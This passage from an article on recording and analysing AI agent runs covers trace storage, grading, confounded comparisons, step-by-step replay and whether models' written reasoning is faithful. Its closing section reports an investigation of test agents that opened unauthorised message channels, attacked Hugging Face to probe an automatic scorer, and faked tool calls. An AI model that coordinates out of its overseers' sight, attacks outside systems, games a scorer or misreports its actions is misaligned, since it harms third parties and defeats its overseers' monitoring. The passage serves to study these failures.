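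He and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after merging. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the 7 or 14 days after merging an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. These results are reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would miss many slower problems. He and colleagues also had no data on which files each change touched, so they could not tell whether a later fix repaired that change.

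Measured gains are smaller for finished software than for code written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After developers had adopted all three generations of AI tools, they made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished software. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps did not increase.

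Comparing 180% with 30% is a little unfair. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* explains that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, which can't release software directly. Without those agents, commits rose by 140%, which is a fairer figure to compare with the 30% but still much larger.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work between writing code and releasing it, and note that new apps may take time to find users, so the gap doesn't show that most of the extra code was bad. A correct date fix can be part of a project that never ships. The success of a release therefore gives little information about any one agent run that contributed to it. A complaint about a particular wrong date is much more informative.

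### Adding the verdict afterwards

The best reply from advocates of wide events is that a team can store the trace when the run ends and add verdicts to it as new fields whenever they arrive. The date-fixing run might get "passed 24 tests" on Monday, "approved by reviewer" on Tuesday and "caused a complaint" three weeks later. An engineer could then compare the runs that led to complaints with those that didn't.

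METR produced its three estimates by applying different rules to the same attempts, and OpenAI used stored attempts to find flaws in SWE-bench Pro's tests. Neither would have been possible with a counter that recorded only "passed" or "failed".

The method requires more than a trace with timings. To grade the date fix again under a new test, the team needs the developer's request, the code before and after the change, and a way to run the code. To attach a later complaint to the run, it needs an ID that connects the run to the commit, the commit to the release, and the release to the customer's order. Each verdict should have its own record, with the grader's name and version, because a later verdict may contradict an earlier one and both are worth keeping.

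The grader also needs checking before anyone applies it to thousands of old runs. *Skill Coverage* (2026) gives a sensible order for labelling stored traces with a model. Two people first label the same sample independently, to see whether the instructions are clear enough for humans to agree. The model then labels that sample, and researchers compare its labels with the people's. They finalize the model's instructions and run it on everything only after this comparison. If the model and the people agree on 90% of a 100-run sample, that agreement rate still has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

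Sampling is a more serious obstacle, because a run that produces a wrong answer without an error is sampled like any successful run. If the shop keeps 1 in 100 traces of such runs, there is a 99% chance that it will have discarded the trace of the faulty date fix by the time the complaint arrives. To be sure of having it, the team would have to keep every trace for as long as it might take to find out whether the result was right.

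For agents, storing every run in full may be practical. The text of the date-fixing run comes to roughly 7,500 tokens, or about 30 kilobytes, if the team stores each message once. A thousand such runs a day would take up only 30 megabytes. Grading them is the larger burden, because at ten minutes each, people would need about 167 hours to judge a single day's runs.

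## Whether traces explain why AI-performed work succeeded

Suppose a team has stored a thousand agent runs and graded them all correctly. Its engineers can compare the successes with the failures, as they would compare slow requests with fast ones, and they will find that some behaviors are more common in the successes. They want to know which of those behaviors made the work succeed, because only those are worth copying.

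### What successful runs have in common

In *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2025) studied 120 runs by three agents that repair software (RepairAgent, AutoCodeRover and OpenHands). About ten of each agent's 40 runs were successful. They divided the runs into 2,822 steps, each with a thought (the reasoning the model writes down), an action and a result. They compared the runs' length, token use and order of actions, and labelled about 14,000 pairs of neighbouring items, such as a thought and the action that followed it.

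In successful runs, agents tended to move between exploring the code, explaining the problem, writing a fix and testing it. Failed runs contained more repetition. RepairAgent repeated its previous action 11.3% of the time in failed runs and 5.3% in successful ones. The result of one action had no visible influence on RepairAgent's next action 6.5% of the time in failed runs and 0.9% in successful ones.

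Occasionally an agent did something that didn't match the thought it had just written. In one run, RepairAgent had a plausible fix and meant to refine it, but submitted an empty one instead, and the run continued to step 38. The mismatch explains that run well, but the counts across runs are weaker evidence. Mismatches occurred in 12 of RepairAgent's 30 failed runs and one of its ten successful runs, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Longer runs also have more steps at which a mismatch can occur, and RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps, compared with 22 for its successful runs. If every step had a 1% chance of a mismatch, about 33% of 40-step runs and 20% of 22-step runs would contain at least one.

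The difference in length does little to explain failure. RepairAgent keeps trying until it finds a fix or reaches its limit of 40 steps, so a run becomes long because it hasn't succeeded yet. Bouzenia and Pradel acknowledge that their analysis found associations but did not establish causes.

Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, also found that failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 12.6% to 82.5%, for three agents on two sets of SWE-bench problems. In over 90% of successful runs, the agent edited the same file as the human who made the original repair, but so did the agent in 59% to 81% of failed runs. Finding the right file is therefore close to necessary for success, but it doesn't explain much of the difference between success and failure.

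They also read the traces of some problems that only one agent had solved. An agent called Prometheus solved a problem in Django after studying how Django already handled similar cases. On another problem, it kept gathering information until it reached a limit, and never wrote a fix. This fits Hollnagel's view that success and failure often come from the same behaviour. It is also a reason not to draw a general rule from a single successful trace.

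### A habit that helps and looks harmful

A comparison across many tasks can even give the wrong direction. Suppose some agents reproduce a bug before they try to fix it and others don't, with these invented results:

| | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | All tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the bug first | 18 of 20 (90%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Did not | 64 of 80 (80%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

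The agents that reproduced the bug succeeded more often on both easy and hard tasks, but less often overall because they faced mostly hard tasks. Difficulty is a confounder because it affects both whether an agent reproduces the bug and whether it succeeds. If half of each group's tasks had been easy and half hard, the success rates would have been 65% for the agents that reproduced the bug and 55% for those that didn't.

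With wide events, an engineer can correct the comparison by also grouping the runs by difficulty. But an agent's trace has no field for difficulty, so someone has to suspect that it matters and then estimate it, for example from how often other agents solve the same task.

Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found a reversal of this kind in 9,374 runs, in which 19 agents attempted the same 500 problems. For every agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when they compared runs on the same problem, using the 416 problems that some agents had solved and others hadn't, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs. Each agent's failed runs were longer overall because hard problems take more steps and also cause more failures.

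Each agent attempted each problem once, so the successful and failed runs on any one problem come from different agents. The stronger agents may simply be more thorough, so the data don't show that longer runs are better.

The agents' actions were more informative than their step counts. On one problem that needed a one-line repair, an agent using Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps and one using GPT-4 took 36. The Claude agent solved it with a single edit, while the GPT-4 agent produced 28 syntax errors and failed. Across the 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit tended to solve more problems, with a correlation of 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1. Agents that spent a larger share of their steps checking their work also tended to solve more, with a correlation of 0.50.

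Mehtiyev and Assunção suggest that a monitoring system could treat early editing as a warning sign. That seems reasonable, because a warning sign only has to predict failure. The correlation is much weaker as an explanation of success. It rests on 19 agents, each of which behaved much the same way on every task. The agent that used Claude 3 Opus began editing at once and solved 15% of the problems, while those that used Claude Opus 4.5 solved nearly 80%, but these models differ in far more than how soon they start editing. One agent spent only 0.1% of its steps on checking and still solved 78.5% of the problems.

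### Telling agents to adopt the habit

A better approach is to prompt an agent to adopt a behavior and see whether it succeeds more often. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this for writing new test files.

One study began with recorded runs by six models on the same 500 problems. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files in 84.9% of its successful runs and 79.7% of its failed ones, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner did so in 92.3% and 82.5%. However, GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% of the problems while writing test files in only 2.4% of its runs, and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 63.4% while writing them in 97.6%. The higher rates of test writing in the first two models' successful runs therefore may not mean that writing tests helps.

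Chen and colleagues then ran four of the models again, with instructions that encouraged or discouraged new test files. Depending on the model, the agents started or stopped writing them on 36.8% to 93.2% of the problems. For each model, the number of problems solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, the amount of computing used changed substantially for three of the models.

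In this setting, a habit that appears in most successful runs seems to contribute little to success. Checking may still be useful, since an agent that writes no new test files can still run the program's existing tests. A benefit of one or two percentage points could also have gone undetected, because each model attempted each problem only once under each set of instructions.

The 2,000 new runs cost about $1,600, or 80 cents each, so many teams could afford experiments like this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point benefit in the invented example, a team would need about 370 runs with the instruction and 370 without it, which would cost about $600. Safety researchers who study pilots or nurses can't run comparable experiments, because no crew can repeat the same flight hundreds of times with no memory of the earlier attempts.

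A team could also run one agent many times on the same task with the same instructions, and compare the successful runs with the failed ones. This removes differences between tasks and between agents. It still leaves some doubt about whether reproducing the bug helped the agent fix it, because a lucky discovery early in a run might lead the agent to do both. The team could remove that doubt too by telling the agent to reproduce the bug in a randomly chosen half of the runs.

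### Rerunning a trace with one step changed

An instruction affects a whole run, so to find out whether a particular step mattered, researchers can change only that step. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes the general method, which is to delete or replace one event in a recorded run, let the agent continue from there, and measure how much the outcome changes.

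Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, used the method to test how well AI models diagnose failed runs. The runs took place in a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issued refunds and corrected stock figures. The test works like this:

1. A model reads a failed run and chooses one step and a replacement action.
2. A program restores the simulation to its state just before that step. It does so by repeating every earlier action, and it checks that each result matches the recording exactly.
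3. The program carries out the replacement action, and the original agent continues to the end without help. This happens five times, because the agent's later choices vary.
4. The program does the same with the agent's original action, again five times.
5. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action.

If the agent succeeds in four of five attempts after the replacement and in one of five after its original action, the score is 60 percentage points. Without the reruns of the original action, the score would include recoveries that the agent would have made anyway.

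Grok 4.7, the highest-scoring of 13 models, averaged 51.3 points on 62 failed runs, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. There were five runs that no model could repair. Canale and Soulis point out that a replacement can rescue a run even if it isn't made at the step where the trouble began.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) makes the related point that the step where a failure becomes visible may not be the step that caused it. The same is true of success. In the date-fixing run, all 24 tests passed in step 11, but the run probably succeeded because the agent had earlier decided to take the customer's country into account.

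Researchers can test such a guess by running the method in reverse, replacing a step of a successful run to see whether the agent still succeeds. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) gives an example from the training of a coding agent, which had to fix a problem with numerical precision. In its third turn, the agent read the test file, which contained the tolerance it needed, and went on to fix the bug with a one-line edit. In the rerun, it read the documentation instead, never found the right tolerance and failed.

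According to the paper, one pair of attempts doesn't establish what a step contributed, even though this explanation looks convincing. If the agent had an even chance of success whichever file it read, one pair in four would show this pattern by luck. With five attempts for each file, the same split, five successes with one and five failures with the other, would happen by luck only about once in a thousand times.

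*Bridge Evidence* (2026) applies the method to agents that search for information. It deletes one of the ten documents a search returned, replays the run from that point, and repeats this for every document and every search. The paper attributes any later change in the agent's behavior to the missing document "and to nothing else". That holds only if the agent would have behaved exactly as recorded had the document not been deleted. If its choices vary from run to run, the researchers also need reruns with nothing deleted, as in *ReplayRCA*.

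Changing one step at a time can miss causes when any one of them is enough for success. Suppose the documentation had also given the right tolerance, and the agent had read both files. The agent would still succeed if either file were removed, so each would appear to contribute nothing, but it would fail if both were removed. The survey describes Causal Agent Replay, which addresses this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. It averages the effect of adding each step over every order in which the steps could be added. In this example, each file gets half the credit. However, the number of combinations doubles with each additional step, so ten steps have 1,024, and each combination may need several reruns.

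Replay also depends on restoring the original situation accurately. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) compares existing methods and reports that Causal Agent Replay had been tested only on two artificial models of cause and effect, and that REFLECT came with no measurement of how closely its replays matched the original runs.

A real shop is harder to restore than a simulated one. An agent can't unsend an email to a customer, and other customers keep buying things while it works. The date-fixing agent's environment is easier to restore because it is mostly code, which a team can copy. The team needs the code as it stood before each step, the text that the model received, and access to the same version of the model.

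### Whether the written reasoning explains the choice

Reading the model's reasoning would be much easier than rerunning the task. Just before its second edit, the date-fixing agent might have written that American customers put the month first, so the code should check the customer's country. AgentTrace would store this text, and AlSayyad and colleagues require its records to be faithful to the agent's "internal and external behavior". But even if the text is copied accurately, it may not describe what led the model to its choice.

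An agent's report of its actions can also differ from what happened on the computer. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a command in an agent's trace doesn't prove that the command ran. Like AgentSight, their system uses the operating system's records, but it links a command to a running program only when exactly one program fits, and it labels the link as inferred rather than causal. The link can still be wrong if the right program is missing from the data. Monitoring the computer also made the test tasks take 62% to 409% longer.

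Operating system records can provide an independent check on an agent's actions, but they don't contain its reasons, so researchers have to check the reasoning in other ways. Bouzenia and Pradel found that agents' thoughts matched their next actions 96% to 99% of the time. The text is therefore a good guide to what an agent is about to do, but a model can write down a plan and follow it without mentioning what made it choose that plan.

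Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). It gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, and the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, the reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1.

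Both models date from early 2025, and the multiple-choice questions they answered need little written reasoning. Agents may leave out less when they have to work through a long repair in writing. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to treat a sensible-looking explanation as complete. The problem may also persist in newer models, since OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

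A team can run a similar test on its own agent. In the date-fixing example, the team could restore the run to the point just after the first tests and remove the message about American dates. If the agent still changed the code to check the customer's country, something else would have been enough to prompt the change, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning.

### METR's reading of the Hugging Face records

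In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately on a set of security tasks, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to find out why.

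Nobody had designed the records to answer that question. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of runs, including the models' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. OpenAI had found most of the transcripts by searching for traces of the message board. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far too much for three people to read in their six days at OpenAI.

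The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to other AI agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents sorted the messages into categories and picked out passages for the investigators to read. The investigators traced messages back to the agents that had written and read them to reconstruct the sequence of events. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

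The AI readers made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about, which could make bad behaviour look more innocent. The investigators checked what they could, but the readers produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR expects some errors remain.

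METR concluded that the agents' attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by" a wish to understand how the automatic scorer worked, rather than a wish to steal the answers to their tasks. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They also believed, wrongly, that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers. A list of the commands they ran would not have revealed that belief. Most of the assignments that one leading coordinator gave other agents concerned ways to satisfy the scorer, which also fits METR's conclusion.

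The conclusion about the agents' motive is tentative because it relies heavily on what they wrote, and their reasoning may have left things out. Agents had also falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests. METR couldn't rerun the agents with, for example, solvable tasks, because about 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated.

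Even so, this is a strong example for those who want to keep detailed records. Because the text still existed, the investigators were able to answer a question that nobody had planned for. If OpenAI had kept only one transcript in 100, about 13 would have remained, and most of the conversations between agents would have been hard to follow.

The records were less useful for explaining what the agents achieved. METR thinks the agents reached several milestones by working together that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have. But it also says it is hard to tell how much of their coordination helped and how much distracted them, and that judging how difficult some of the milestones were might take further experiments.

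An attack on another company prompted this reading, though OpenAI has said that its agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May. METR agreed on the terms of its investigation on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of computing for it.
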